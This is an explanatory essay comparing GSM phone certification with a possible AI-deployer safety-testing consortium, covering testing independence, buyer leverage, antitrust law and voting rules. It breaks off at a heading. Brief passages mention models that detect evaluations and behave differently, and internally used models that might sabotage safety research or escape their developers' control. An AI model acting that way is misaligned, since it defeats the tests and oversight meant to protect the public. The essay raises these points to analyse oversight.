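# Can telecom-style industry consortia produce credible AI safety evaluation?

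## How mobile phones came to be tested, and what credible testing means

An industry consortium is a body that its member companies own and govern. Since the late 1980s, groups of mobile network operators have helped decide which phones people could buy and connect, although the operators did not make phones. They agreed on technical requirements, helped write the tests and later ran a certification scheme with the manufacturers. Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) models made by others could try a similar approach by agreeing on a set of safety tests and rejecting models that fail them. It is less clear whether outsiders could trust the results, because telecom testing existed mainly to make equipment work together, which is a different kind of property from safety.

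The companies that train AI models, called developers here, currently do much of the safety testing of their own products. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the routine among the Forum's members, which are leading developers. An internal team assesses a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outside assessors join in "where appropriate". Governments have begun to build up their own testing. Nine countries and the European Union share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they set up in November 2024. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. A consortium of AI users would be another such evaluator, but its members would also be the customers.

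### Makers, operators and authorities

Manufacturers such as Nokia and Motorola designed and built phones. Operators ran the networks and sold many of the phones to their subscribers. State authorities managed the radio spectrum and gave type approval, which is official permission to sell and connect a product model after samples have passed set tests. The rough counterparts in AI are developers, deployers and governments. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own products or operations, such as a bank that builds a customer service agent on a bought-in model.

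The match is poor in two ways. First, many developers also deploy their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell assistants directly to the public, so they can reach users without another deployer's consent, whereas a phone was close to useless without a network. Second, some of the largest deployers own part of a developer. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A consortium that admitted such companies would include members that gain when a particular model passes.

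In *The Road To GSM* (2007), Haug, who chaired the group that wrote the European standard, describes the Europe of 1982 as a place of telecommunications monopolies and strict regulation. A single state authority could run the network, set commercial policy and decide which telephones customers could connect to it. In 1988 the European Commission required each member state to entrust type approval, from 1 July 1989, to a body independent of any company offering telecom goods or services, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1988/301*. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1993 that directorates of one authority are not independent of each other (summarised by the legal database Lexploria). The Commission restated the rule in *Commission Directive 2008/63/EC* (2008), explaining that a competitor that monitors approvals has an "obvious conflict of interest".

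### From a working group to compulsory approval, and back

In the early 1980s, Western Europe had several incompatible analogue mobile systems, and its phones were expensive. In June 1982 the Netherlands warned CEPT, the association of the region's postal and telecom administrations, that incompatible systems would soon fill a newly available radio band. CEPT set up a working group called the Groupe Spécial Mobile (GSM), and the standard it wrote was named GSM after the group's initials.

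Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser (2013), in *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*, trace how participation in developing the GSM standard widened. At first only administrations and operators took part. Manufacturers could contribute from 1987, but only as members of an operator's delegation. In the same year operators signed an agreement to open GSM networks in 1991. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), founded in 1988, took over the GSM group in 1989, and manufacturers could then join in their own right. Selian (2001), in *From 2G to 3G*, credits ETSI's equal treatment of administrations, operators and manufacturers with speeding up the work. The group froze its first full set of specifications, about 5,000 pages, in January 1990. In 1998 the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) opened the work to organisations worldwide, and it has written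 the standards for later generations of mobile networks.

Phones needed approval before they could be sold, but Selian reports that no approval process was ready when handheld GSM phones first appeared, so nearly a year passed before they were fit for sale. Authorities used an interim form of approval until European law provided a permanent system. A first directive in 1986 had begun to make countries recognise each other's approvals. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 91/263/EEC* (1991), known as the Terminal Directive, completed this change by making an approval from any member state valid throughout the Community market.

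Operators strongly influenced the content of these compulsory tests. In June 1992 the Community told its trading partners that it was preparing a regulation on GSM phones. According to the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade's *TBT/Notif.92.144* (1992), the regulation was based on a 166-page conformity specification from the group that the operators had formed under their 1987 agreement. The phones' buyers thus drafted the specification, and the state made it binding. Early GSM's success can't be credited to private testing alone, because a phone that failed in those years could not lawfully go on sale.

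Approvals could take up to 18 months, when many products had a market life of less than three years, according to the European Parliament's *Radio equipment and telecommunication terminal equipment and mutual recognition of their conformity* (1998), a summary of the bill that replaced the system. The Commission wanted manufacturers to test their own equipment and declare that it complied, as makers of television sets and computers already did. This led to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 1999/5/EC* (1999), usually called the R&TTE Directive, for radio and telecommunications terminal equipment. Member states had to apply it from 8 April 2000, and a newer directive replaced it after 2014.

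Two of its provisions are important for the comparison with AI. Manufacturers no longer had a general legal duty to prove that a phone worked with the network, although the Commission could reimpose one for a given class of equipment. Operators also lost the right to refuse connection on technical grounds to a phone that met the remaining legal requirements. A state could authorise an operator to disconnect equipment that did serious damage, and in an emergency the operator could disconnect it before getting authorisation, provided it offered the user a free alternative. But operators did not have to stock or promote any phone, and refusing to do so remained their main way to exert pressure. The legislators also expressly welcomed voluntary certification schemes that respected competition law, and in August 1999 operators and manufacturers founded the Global Certification Forum to fill the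 gap.

The Global Certification Forum's history, *A Foundation for the Future*, wrongly says that the European Community announced the R&TTE Directive in 1995. The Commission formally proposed it on 4 June 1997, according to the European Parliament's 1997 entry for the directive, and it was adopted on 9 March 1999. The forum's date may refer to some earlier consultation. But the forum also says that operators next started a certification task force in 1997, which fits a 1997 proposal better.

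### One phone, from specification to shop

One requirement for the first GSM phones shows how the parts of such a system work together. GSM sends speech as a stream of short digital frames. Interference corrupts some of them, and the phone has to detect these, or the listener will hear them as noise.

A specification sets out what the phone must do. For this requirement, it is GSM 05.05, which requires the phone to let through fewer than one undetected bad frame every ten seconds, on average, when the receiver picks up only random radio input.

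A conformance test then checks whether a product does what the specification requires. For each test, ETSI's *Attachment requirements for Global System for Mobile communications (GSM) mobile stations* (1993) gives the purpose, a pointer to the detailed procedure, the limit, the specification clause the limit comes from, a justification and the relevant article of European law. The one-line justification for the bad-frame test is that more errors would degrade the speech channel. For approval testing, laboratories used a system simulator, a machine that imitates a network. Hillebrand and colleagues recount that the operators' group specified the simulator and coordinated its purchase.

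Someone has to vouch for the laboratory, and accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a particular kind of test. Under the Terminal Directive, each state designated laboratories by published criteria and had to cancel the designation of any that stopped meeting them.

A phone could then go for type approval. The manufacturer applied to a "notified body", an organisation that a state had appointed for the task, and handed over a specimen with design drawings, component lists and earlier test reports. If the phone passed, the body issued a certificate that allowed phones of that type to connect to the public network. The manufacturer then had to report any change that might affect compliance, and the notified body either checked finished phones at random intervals or inspected the factory's quality system. A manufacturer could skip the specimen examination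 if a notified body had approved its quality system for both design and production.

Certification is a statement, under a scheme's own rules, that a product has met the scheme's criteria. It may be voluntary, as the Global Certification Forum's was, and the Forum's certificate gave no legal permission to sell a phone. A manufacturer could run the tests once, in the laboratory and in field trials on live networks, and many operators would accept the result. An operator might still run further tests of its own, a step called operator acceptance, before it sold the certified phone to its subscribers.

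Testing starts from the written specification, so a fault that the specification does not cover can pass through every stage. The tests required by law were also narrower than the full conformance suite. ETSI noted that its regulatory requirements and the full suite "need not be identical", so an approved phone had not necessarily passed every test.

### Interoperability and safety

European law listed interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together, separately from safety. The essential requirements in the 1991 Terminal Directive began with the safety of users and network staff, followed by electromagnetic compatibility, protection of the network and good use of the radio spectrum, and then two requirements on interoperability. In 1999 the European Parliament and Council made interoperability optional but kept health and safety mandatory for all equipment,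 along with electromagnetic compatibility and, for radio equipment, proper use of the spectrum.

So the private scheme that grew up in 1999 took over the interoperability side of the old regime. Safety remained a legal requirement, though manufacturers could now demonstrate it largely through their own tests and declarations. This makes the phone precedent considerably weaker as a basis for private safety evaluation.

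When a phone cannot hold a call, its owner notices on the first day and complains to the operator, which loses call revenue and some of its reputation. Operators therefore had a selfish reason to pay for good tests, and they could find out within weeks of a phone's launch whether the tests had been any good. Garbled data returned by an AI model to a deployer's software is a fault of this kind, and deployers will find it without any consortium.

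Safety faults often lack these features. A model might give usable help with a biological weapon to one user in several million. The deployer would see nothing unusual in its accounts, and the victims would probably not be its customers. Tests may also miss the fault, because some models can detect when they are being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and may behave differently. A deployer that buys a weak safety test may not find out for years.

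The distinction between the two properties has exceptions, which help show what a deployer consortium could do well. ETSI's interworking requirements included tests of emergency calls, one of them for a phone with no subscriber identity available. Few users make such a call, and a failure could kill someone, yet the industry's ordinary testing caught the fault because engineers had specified the behaviour in advance. Some AI safety faults also hurt the deployer. If an agent leaks a client's files or deletes a company's records, the deployer bears much of the loss and so has a strong reason to test for such faults. The case for a consortium is strongest for faults that can be specified in advance and that hurt its own members.

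### Five questions for any evaluation scheme

Five questions help readers judge whether any testing scheme is credible. Are the testers competent? Do they have enough access to the product? Are they independent of the companies they test? Does a failed test have consequences? Can outsiders see the results? The Terminal Directive had rules on all five points, and those rules are a useful standard for comparison because legislators wrote them for a product far simpler than an AI model.

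On competence, the Council of the European Communities required inspection staff to have sound technical training and adequate experience of the particular tests, which presupposes a settled body of tests. AI evaluation is less mature, and governments have refocused their own network on the science of measurement itself. One difficulty, described in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, is that a model given an identical prompt twice may answer differently because of an update, a changed setting or chance, so one passed test shows little. Randomness alone does not rule out credible testing, since the bad-frame limit for phones was also an average. Phone testers, however, knew what they were averaging and over what input, and few AI safety tests yet specify these as clearly.

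Telecom testers had generous access. A notified body routinely received the design documents and could ask for extra specimens if the tests needed them. Manufacturers also had to build special test functions into each phone so that a laboratory could operate it from outside. A tester who can reach an AI model only through its public interface may wrongly report that a dangerous capability is absent, because safeguards can mask a capability that a determined attacker could later unlock. The closest equivalent to the phone's test functions would be a version of the model with its safeguards removed, along with records of its internal reasoning.

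The independence rules were strict. A notified body and its responsible staff could not be designers, manufacturers or suppliers of terminal equipment, nor could they be network operators or service providers. Inspectors' pay could not depend on how many tests they did or on the results. Manufacturers chose which notified body to use, which gave each body some reason to be lenient, so applicants had to declare in writing that they had not lodged the same application elsewhere. By these standards, a consortium of deployers could set requirements but would have to hire testers independent of both deployers and developers.

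A phone that failed could not lawfully be put on the market. Even after approval, if a phone turned out to break the essential requirements, the member state had to withdraw it from sale or restrict it, and the notified body had to withdraw the certificate if the approved type itself was at fault. The outside assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes have a more modest purpose, which is to confirm a developer's safety claims or build confidence in them. If a product failed its tests, the only serious consequence that a consortium without legal powers could impose is that its members would not buy it.

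Telecom testing was weakest on openness. Notified bodies shared information about certificates with each other, but otherwise had to keep what they learned confidential from everyone except the state. The public could see which bodies and laboratories were approved but had no right to read the test reports. This secrecy did little harm where interoperability was concerned, because any buyer could find out whether a phone worked. Nobody can check whether an AI model is safe by using it for a week, so an AI scheme needs to publish more than telecom did.

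How much more evaluators should publish is disputed, because some test materials are themselves dangerous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should state what risk they are testing for and what kind of use the test represents, so that readers can judge how far a result applies. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian position as a case for maximum transparency, with an exception for sensitive details, such as data sets on chemical, biological or cyber attacks and successful methods of breaking a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help attackers and could also spoil the test, since developers might train later models on the questions. Outsiders would then be able to read the method and the result, but for the most hazardous risks they would have to take the test items on trust.

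## Bringing buyers together and giving them the power to refuse

A consortium's refusal to buy is more likely to worry a developer if the members spend a lot, have good alternatives and all keep to the refusal. Mobile operators were unusually well placed in all three respects, and the state was responsible for much of that advantage.

### Why phone makers needed the operators

A mobile network needs radio spectrum, which states handed out sparingly. Temple, the British civil servant who drafted the operators' founding agreement, counts government policy among the causes of GSM's success. According to *GSM MOU* (Temple, 2007), member states typically licensed two competing operators and put both behind the GSM standard. A manufacturer that fell out with both operators in a country therefore had almost no other buyers there.

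Operators also influenced the price customers paid for a phone. When Britain had four mobile networks, a phone that would have retailed at £250 sold for £20 or less with a one- or two-year contract, according to the UK Parliament's *Mobile Telephone Crime*. The networks paid a bonus for each new customer, and the money filtered down through service providers and dealers. A phone left out of these deals would have cost about £230 more than its rivals, so operators could seriously hurt its sales without banning it.

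### The agreement of September 1987

In the mid-1980s suppliers had little reason to develop equipment before operators ordered it, but operators could not order equipment that nobody made. Temple's solution was a Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), which the operators signed in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) gives the usual count of 15 operators from 13 countries, while Temple counts 14. The difference probably comes from Britain, because *3G Mobile Licensing Policy* (Selian) lists three British signatories, including the government's Department of Trade and Industry.

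The operators promised that their next networks would follow a common standard and open in 1991, as Temple recalled for Ericsson's *All agreed*. The common standard created a market large enough for manufacturers to plan their investment, and the date gave the work momentum. The eight-page agreement also committed the signatories to coordinating their timetables for buying and commissioning equipment. In Ingenia's *A spectrum of generations games*, Temple says the idea was for operators to take the risk out of a new technology for each other by combining their buying power.

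The operators invited bids in January 1988 and wanted working networks by the first quarter of 1991. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1990* (1990), three of the bidders, AEG, Alcatel and Nokia, put the development cost at DM 300 to 500 million, nearly all of which they had to spend before a pilot system ran in 1990. There were only 15 possible customers, and a losing bidder would have found little use for its work elsewhere. The three companies therefore bid jointly, and the Commission did not object because none of them could realistically have covered the cost and met the deadlines alone. Hillebrand records that operators had signed ten contracts for network equipment by the autumn of 1988.

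The MoU was only partly a private commercial agreement. Most of its signatories were state monopolies, or had been until recently. Before they signed, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* (1987) had urged telecom administrations to start service by 1991 at the latest, and a directive of the same year had reserved radio frequencies for GSM.

The promise also had a large gap. It covered networks, but the Commission noted that the invitations to bid did not extend to phones. Manufacturers could expect customers for phones once the networks opened, but no operator had contracted to buy any. The first network opened in Finland in 1991, and most of the others came later. When Telecom Finland and Vodafone signed the first roaming agreement in June 1992, Selian reports, operators were very worried that phones were either unavailable or had only interim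 approval. Temple credits Mannesmann, a new German operator, with pushing hardest for a supply of phones, since it "had no other choice". Manufacturers had the leverage in those months, because an operator with a finished network and no phones to sell could hardly refuse what they offered.

AI deployers could copy the MoU only loosely. The operators offered manufacturers a market that did not yet exist, whereas deployers already buy many AI models, so a promise to buy would add little. They could instead promise to move their existing spending, from an announced date, to models that have passed a named test. The date would have to be realistic for developers. GSM's suppliers had more than three years between the signing and the planned opening, but AI developers often release new models within months of the last ones. Deployers would therefore need to announce the test well before they knew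 which models would be tested.

### A number that the network could read

GSM's designers also gave operators a technical way to refuse a phone. Every phone carries an identity number, the International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI). CEPT's *Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (1993) sets out the original 15-digit format. The first six digits were the Type Approval Code, which all phones of one approved type shared. Two more identified the factory, six were a serial number and one was spare. The network could request this number from a phone over the air.

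The operator could then check the answer against three lists, which ETSI's *Digital cellular telecommunications system (Phase 2); International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (2000) defines. The white list held the number series of all permitted equipment, the black list equipment to be barred, and the grey list equipment that the network would admit but track. If a phone was on the black list or missing from the white list, the network had to end its call or refuse it access, except for emergency calls. An operator that entered only approved types on its white list would therefore have shut out every unapproved phone. A separate two-digit field identified the phone's software version, so an operator could bar one faulty version without barring other phones of the same type.

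ETSI intended this system for action against stolen phones and against equipment that the network could no longer tolerate for technical reasons. But it left the use of the lists to each operator's discretion, and the British record suggests that some hardly used them. In January 2002, about a decade after GSM's launch, two of the five UK networks could not bar stolen phones (Patel, 2003, *Tackling mobile phone theft in the UK*), so they can hardly have been using the same number to keep out unapproved types. Tech Monitor names the two as Vodafone and BT Cellnet, and reports that they had resisted government pressure, arguing that barring was not cost effective and that customers did not want it. Ministers considered legislation, and both networks agreed the following month to invest in barring.

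Britain may not be typical, and theft is a different problem from a technical fault. Still, the episode suggests that buyers may not use a power to refuse just because they have it. Vodafone and BT Cellnet would have paid for the equipment, while much of the benefit would have gone to people whose phones were not stolen. Patel also reports that in June 2003 only a minority of the more than 500 networks in the GSM Association, the operators' trade body, had joined its shared database of stolen phones, so a phone that every British network blocked could still work abroad.

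The code is no longer tied to approval. TAC now stands for Type Allocation Code. The GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026) describes how the association issues the codes to manufacturers and brand owners worldwide and keeps a block list of flagged devices.

A deployer could keep a similar white list of AI models. Many companies already route requests from their staff and software through a gateway, which could pass on only those addressed to approved models and versions. But when a deployer reaches a model over the internet, the developer could change the model without changing its name. Phones had a related problem, since thieves altered their identity numbers until Britain made reprogramming a crime in 2002. A deployer that runs a model on its own machines can check for changes by comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version.

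### Who could refuse an AI model

Businesses now provide a large part of the main developers' income. According to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from business customers. OpenAI had expected to reach that point only at the end of the year. Its annualised revenue, a recent rate of sales projected over a full year, was $50 billion in October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

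These customers can, in principle, leave easily. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time while its bills for computing power are fixed. In practice, a deployer that changes models has to rewrite instructions, repeat its own tests and retrain staff, but it does not have to replace millions of handsets or rebuild a network. The threat to leave is therefore more believable than in many industries.

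Members also need an alternative to the model they refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading general-purpose models, so a deployer that refuses one company's model has perhaps two close substitutes. That is enough if only one model fails. But all three could fail the same test, which is quite possible because developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Members would then have to accept a weaker model, keep an older one or use one that failed. The operators were in much the same position in 1992, when they had networks but no phones.

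Among deployers, the cloud companies have the greatest reach. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell other developers' models to thousands of business customers, and any one of them could remove a model from its catalogue with a single decision. They are also the least likely to do so, because each has a stake in a leading developer or is one, and developers are among the largest buyers of their computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

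Software firms buy models to build into their products, and they often offer users a choice of several. Refusing a model is difficult for them because developers also sell competing products. Blake attributes the growth in OpenAI's business sales partly to OpenAI's own coding agents and ChatGPT Work. If a maker of coding software dropped OpenAI's newest model, some of its users could move to OpenAI's tool. Phone manufacturers could not take customers from network operators in this way, because they did not run networks.

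Banks have more reason to join. They bear heavy losses when a system leaks data or makes unauthorised payments, and their regulators already expect them to check outside suppliers. Hospitals have similar reasons, but they often receive AI as part of a patient records system. The software supplier then chooses the model, and the hospital can refuse only the whole product. Public buyers may be the most dependable members. A tax office has no competitors that could gain by adopting a better model first, so it loses less by waiting, and a government can require a test result in its purchasing rules. But one government department is a small customer for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

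Much of a developer's activity doesn't depend on any of these buyers. Nearly half of OpenAI's revenue still comes from consumers, who subscribe directly. This matters most for misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon needs only a personal account.

Buyers have even less leverage over models that a developer keeps for its own use, because nobody is buying them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as describing a business plan centred on using AI to develop better AI. A model used that way might cause serious harm before any customer had seen it, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping its owner's control. Members could try to make their purchases of released models conditional on tests of unreleased ones. But they would be asking a developer to open its most closely guarded systems in return for orders for a different product, and they could not check for themselves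 that it had shown them everything.

### What a refusal would cost a developer

A rough calculation shows how much pressure a consortium could apply. The developer loses the profit it would have made on the refused sales for as long as the refusal lasts:

Lost margin = annual revenue × share refused × margin × days / 365

Margin here means the share of each lost dollar of sales that the developer doesn't recover through lower costs. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion and a 50% margin would lose about $247 million if customers who provide 30% of its revenue refused a model for 60 days. If enough of those customers bought the model anyway to cut that share to 10%, it would lose about $82 million.

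Reaching 30% would be hard. If businesses provide half of the revenue, members would have to account for 60% of all business sales. They would also have to stop buying from the developer altogether, but in most cases they would refuse only the model that failed and keep using its predecessor. A bank that stays on last year's model still pays the developer, perhaps at a somewhat lower price. The actual loss from refusing one model could therefore be a fraction of $247 million.

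The loss could be larger or smaller, depending on the margin. A developer that has already committed to paying for computing power saves little when customers leave. If it saved nothing, the loss in the example would double to about $493 million. But if computing power is scarce, the developer can use the freed capacity to serve other customers or train its next model, so it loses much less.

How much the loss matters also depends on the developer's finances. At OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, the same assumptions give a loss of about $1.2 billion. Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's reading, has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company in that position could easily afford a 60-day refusal if it thought a principle was at stake. But it would be more likely to compare the loss with the cost of fixing the fault, and then a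 few hundred million dollars could matter a good deal. Many safety faults would cost less than that to fix. Others have no known fix, and in those cases a refusal would only delay sales.

### Why each member would prefer the others to refuse

Now suppose repairing the fault would cost the developer $150 million, including the delay. The consortium has six members, each providing 5% of the developer's $10 billion revenue, so each refusal costs the developer about $41 million over the 60 days. If four members refuse, the developer would lose $164 million, so it makes the repair, but if only three refuse, it would lose $123 million, so it waits.

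Suppose also that going without the model costs each member $20 million, and that the repair is worth $30 million to each member, whether or not it joined the refusal. These figures are invented, but the same pattern holds for many other figures. The table shows a member's gain or loss compared with everybody buying the faulty model.

| Number of other members refusing | This member refuses | This member buys |
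|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | +$10 million | +$30 million |
| 3 | +$10 million | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | −$20 million | 0 |

A member gains by refusing only when exactly three others refuse. If more refuse, it gets the repair anyway and does better by buying. If fewer refuse, it pays $20 million and gets no repair. All six members would be better off if they all refused than if none did, but each would then have a reason to buy instead. Once three have done so, the developer no longer needs to make the repair.

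The developer can speed this up by offering one member a discount. When exactly four members are refusing, each is only $10 million better off than if it bought, so a slightly larger discount, about 12% of the member's bill for the period, would win one of them over. The developer would then lose about $133 million in all, which is less than the repair would cost. Competition between members also makes refusing harder, because a bank that refuses a useful model may lose customers to a bank that has quietly started using it. If a fault harms only outsiders, the repair would be worth almost nothing to the members, so none of them would have a financial reason to refuse.

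GSM's operators faced a much easier problem. Each new signatory gave the existing members' customers another country where their phones would work, and let manufacturers spread their costs over more equipment. Temple recalls that nobody wanted to be left out, and membership passed 100 operators in 1994, according to the GSMA's *Our history*. An operator that chose a different standard would mainly have hurt itself, whereas a deployer that breaks ranks over a safety test gains from it. This is probably the greatest weakness in the comparison between the two industries.

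Members could try to hold each other to a refusal by publishing what each of them buys, putting down deposits that a defector would forfeit, or signing a contract that forbids them to use a model that fails the evaluation. The contract would be the most effective of these, but also the most likely to lead to litigation.

### The law on joint refusal

The US Supreme Court considered a very similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and makers of competing burners, tested burners in its laboratories for safety, usefulness and durability and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice but did not get the seal. It alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved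 ones, that the association did not test by objective standards, and that competitors influenced the results. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas to customers who used unapproved burners.

The lower courts dismissed the complaint because it did not show harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agreement to deny gas to a product's users, if proved, belonged to a class of restraints that the law forbids regardless of how much they harm the market. The Court was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so it did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether the burner was safe.

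A deployer consortium uncomfortably resembles this case. Gas companies did not make heaters, just as deployers do not make models, but both can make a product useless by refusing to connect it. The resemblance would be closest if rival developers joined the consortium and helped shape the test, and the members then refused a competitor's model.

The Supreme Court later softened the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a case about a retailer expelled from a buying cooperative. It limited automatic condemnation largely to groups that have market power or control something competitors need. For other groups, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. This helps a small consortium more than a large one, because a share of purchases big enough to influence a developer is also evidence of market power.

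Under US antitrust law, a safety goal does not by itself justify restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. A consortium could still argue that reliable testing improves competition by helping buyers compare models, but it could not defend a ban simply by arguing that society would be safer with fewer models on sale.

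Testing carries much less legal risk when buyers have no duty to refuse products. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court found no antitrust violation where an oil industry association had been slow to certify a new type of pump rod but oil companies remained free to buy it uncertified. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 also requires courts to weigh the effects of standards work, including the use of standards in conformity assessment, and reduces the damages a standards body must pay if it has notified the authorities in advance. Member companies that take part and stand to benefit directly do not receive the same protection from triple damages.

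European law sets a similar limit. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standardisation agreement normally raises no problem if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. One example the guidelines give of a serious restriction is an association that sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that don't meet it. An agreement that doesn't meet the four conditions may still be lawful if its members can prove that its benefits outweigh the harm and that consumers share in those benefits.

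The safest design, then, is for the consortium to write the test and publish the result, and for each member to decide separately whether to buy. Members could require the certificate in their own purchasing terms, as long as each did so independently. But this leaves every member free to buy uncertified systems. To bind its members, a consortium would need legislation or a regulator to require them to refuse such systems, much as European states made type approval compulsory for phones.

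## Membership, votes and control by suppliers

If members can buy what they like, a consortium's influence comes mainly from its test, and whoever controls the votes on that test can make it easier or harder to pass. Telecom has two main models for sharing votes between buyers and manufacturers. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, gives every qualifying member company an equal vote and seeks broad agreement. The Global Certification Forum (GCF), which sets the tests for its phone certificate, counts the votes of operators and manufacturers separately, and a disputed proposal needs a majority of each group (a "dual majority").

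### Why operators gave up half the power

In the late 1990s, with compulsory interoperability tests about to end, operators began planning a replacement scheme inside the GSM Association, at first without the manufacturers. The Global Certification Forum says complexity and high costs hindered the attempt, but gives no figures. Each operator had tests suited to its own network, so a common scheme probably meant either choosing among them or paying to run them all.

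The operators then turned to the manufacturers. Some resisted at first because they were glad to be free of compulsory tests, but a shared scheme would spare them from repeating similar tests for every operator. The two sides reached the London Agreement on 24 August 1999. GCF's history lists ten operators, including BT Cellnet, Swisscom and MTN, and eight manufacturers, including Nokia, Motorola and Siemens. GCF's director general counts nine manufacturers (Nielsen (2024), in *25 years of GCF*), but the list of names is probably better evidence. The operators and manufacturers agreed that decisions would need a dual majority, which gave the companies whose phones needed testing half the power over the tests.

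Frequent disagreements slowed early decisions. Operators wanted more tests, while manufacturers wanted to test only the features that the core specifications explicitly defined. GCF mediated by checking that each proposed test matched a requirement in a specification. This worked for phones because the specifications were already detailed. AI has few agreed specifications, so developers could keep out almost any new safety test by arguing that no specification requires it.

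### How the two bodies decide

3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards bodies, such as ETSI in Europe and CCSA in China, and is not itself a legal entity. A company that joins one of these bodies can then register as a 3GPP member. Under the Working Procedures in effect since January 2026 (3GPP, 2026), technical groups first seek consensus. A group can reach consensus without unanimity, but not while an important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantial issue.

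If a small minority holds out, the chair can declare a "working agreement", and the group carries on with the approach most members prefer. Any member organisation can challenge the agreement and force a formal vote. If less than 71% of the votes cast support it, the group has to reverse every change that relied on it. The same threshold applies to other technical votes. Abstentions do not count, and a vote at a meeting normally needs a quorum of 30% of the companies on the group's voting list.

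Companies get onto that list by attending meetings. A member can vote from the second face-to-face meeting it attends, provided it did not miss three face-to-face meetings in a row between the two, or from the third consecutive meeting of any kind it attends. It loses the vote if it misses three face-to-face meetings in a row, or two meetings in a row when at least one is online.

When the pandemic moved meetings online, members argued about the purpose of these rules in comments collected in 3GPP's *Voting Rights* (2021). Huawei said that none of the proposed online checks showed as much commitment as sending delegates to a physical meeting. Novamint, which spoke up for smaller and newer members, replied that tying votes to attendance would increasingly favour big companies. Deutsche Telekom wanted every member to have a vote in every group. Samsung objected that members might then force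 votes instead of looking for a compromise.

An AI consortium that copied the attendance rule would probably strengthen developers, because they have staff who work only on model evaluation. A hospital or tax office has little reason to send an engineer to several meetings a year on the subject.

The *Articles of Association* (2025) of the Global Certification Forum (GCF) reserve votes for two kinds of full member: operators with their own spectrum licence and network, and manufacturers that take responsibility for certifying their products. Each member has one vote, and each group elects up to six directors of its own. A general meeting needs at least five members from each group. If it falls short, whoever attends the adjourned meeting forms the quorum, so a boycott by one group can delay business by only a day.

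Test companies and other interested parties can join as observers. They have no vote, but they can propose new work and chair the Steering Group, according to the Global Certification Forum's *Membership options*. The Steering Group agrees the "work items" that define new certification criteria, according to the Forum's *Board of Directors* page. Members aim for consensus there too, and use the dual majority only "if needed" (Nielsen, 2014, *GCF Antenna Testing*). Members vote on the criteria, not on individual phones.

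### Ten operators and eight manufacturers

The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose the ten operators and eight manufacturers from the London meeting each cast one vote. A 71% majority requires 13 of the 18 votes, while a dual majority requires six operators and five manufacturers.

| Votes in favour | Share of all votes | 71% rule | Dual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators, 3 manufacturers | 72% | Passes | Fails |
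| 6 operators, 5 manufacturers | 61% | Fails | Passes |
| 10 operators, 2 manufacturers | 67% | Fails | Fails |
| 8 operators, 5 manufacturers | 72% | Passes | Passes |

If all the operators want a stricter test, they need to win over only three manufacturers under the 71% rule but five under the dual majority. But a proposal that wins a narrow majority on each side can pass by dual majority and still fall well short of 71%.

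Blocking a proposal is also easier under the dual majority, at least for manufacturers. Under the 71% rule, it takes six votes against, or a third of this small group. In a large group, slightly more than 29% is enough. Under the dual majority, four manufacturers, just 22% of the membership, can block a proposal because the other four are not a majority of the eight manufacturers.

Abstentions widen the difference between the two rules. Suppose the ten operators and three manufacturers vote in favour and the other five manufacturers abstain. 3GPP counts only the votes cast, so the proposal has 100%. GCF measures each majority against the members present and entitled to vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and the proposal fails.

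The dual majority protects whichever side has fewer members, so it does not always help suppliers. By April 2014, GCF had 20 full operators and 59 full manufacturers, according to Nielsen's figures. If they had all voted in a single pool, manufacturers would have held about 75% of the votes, enough to pass anything under a 71% rule without any operator's support.

In AI, developers would be the smaller side. A consortium might have hundreds of deployers but only five developers that train leading models. Any three of those five could block a test that every deployer wanted.

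### One company with several votes

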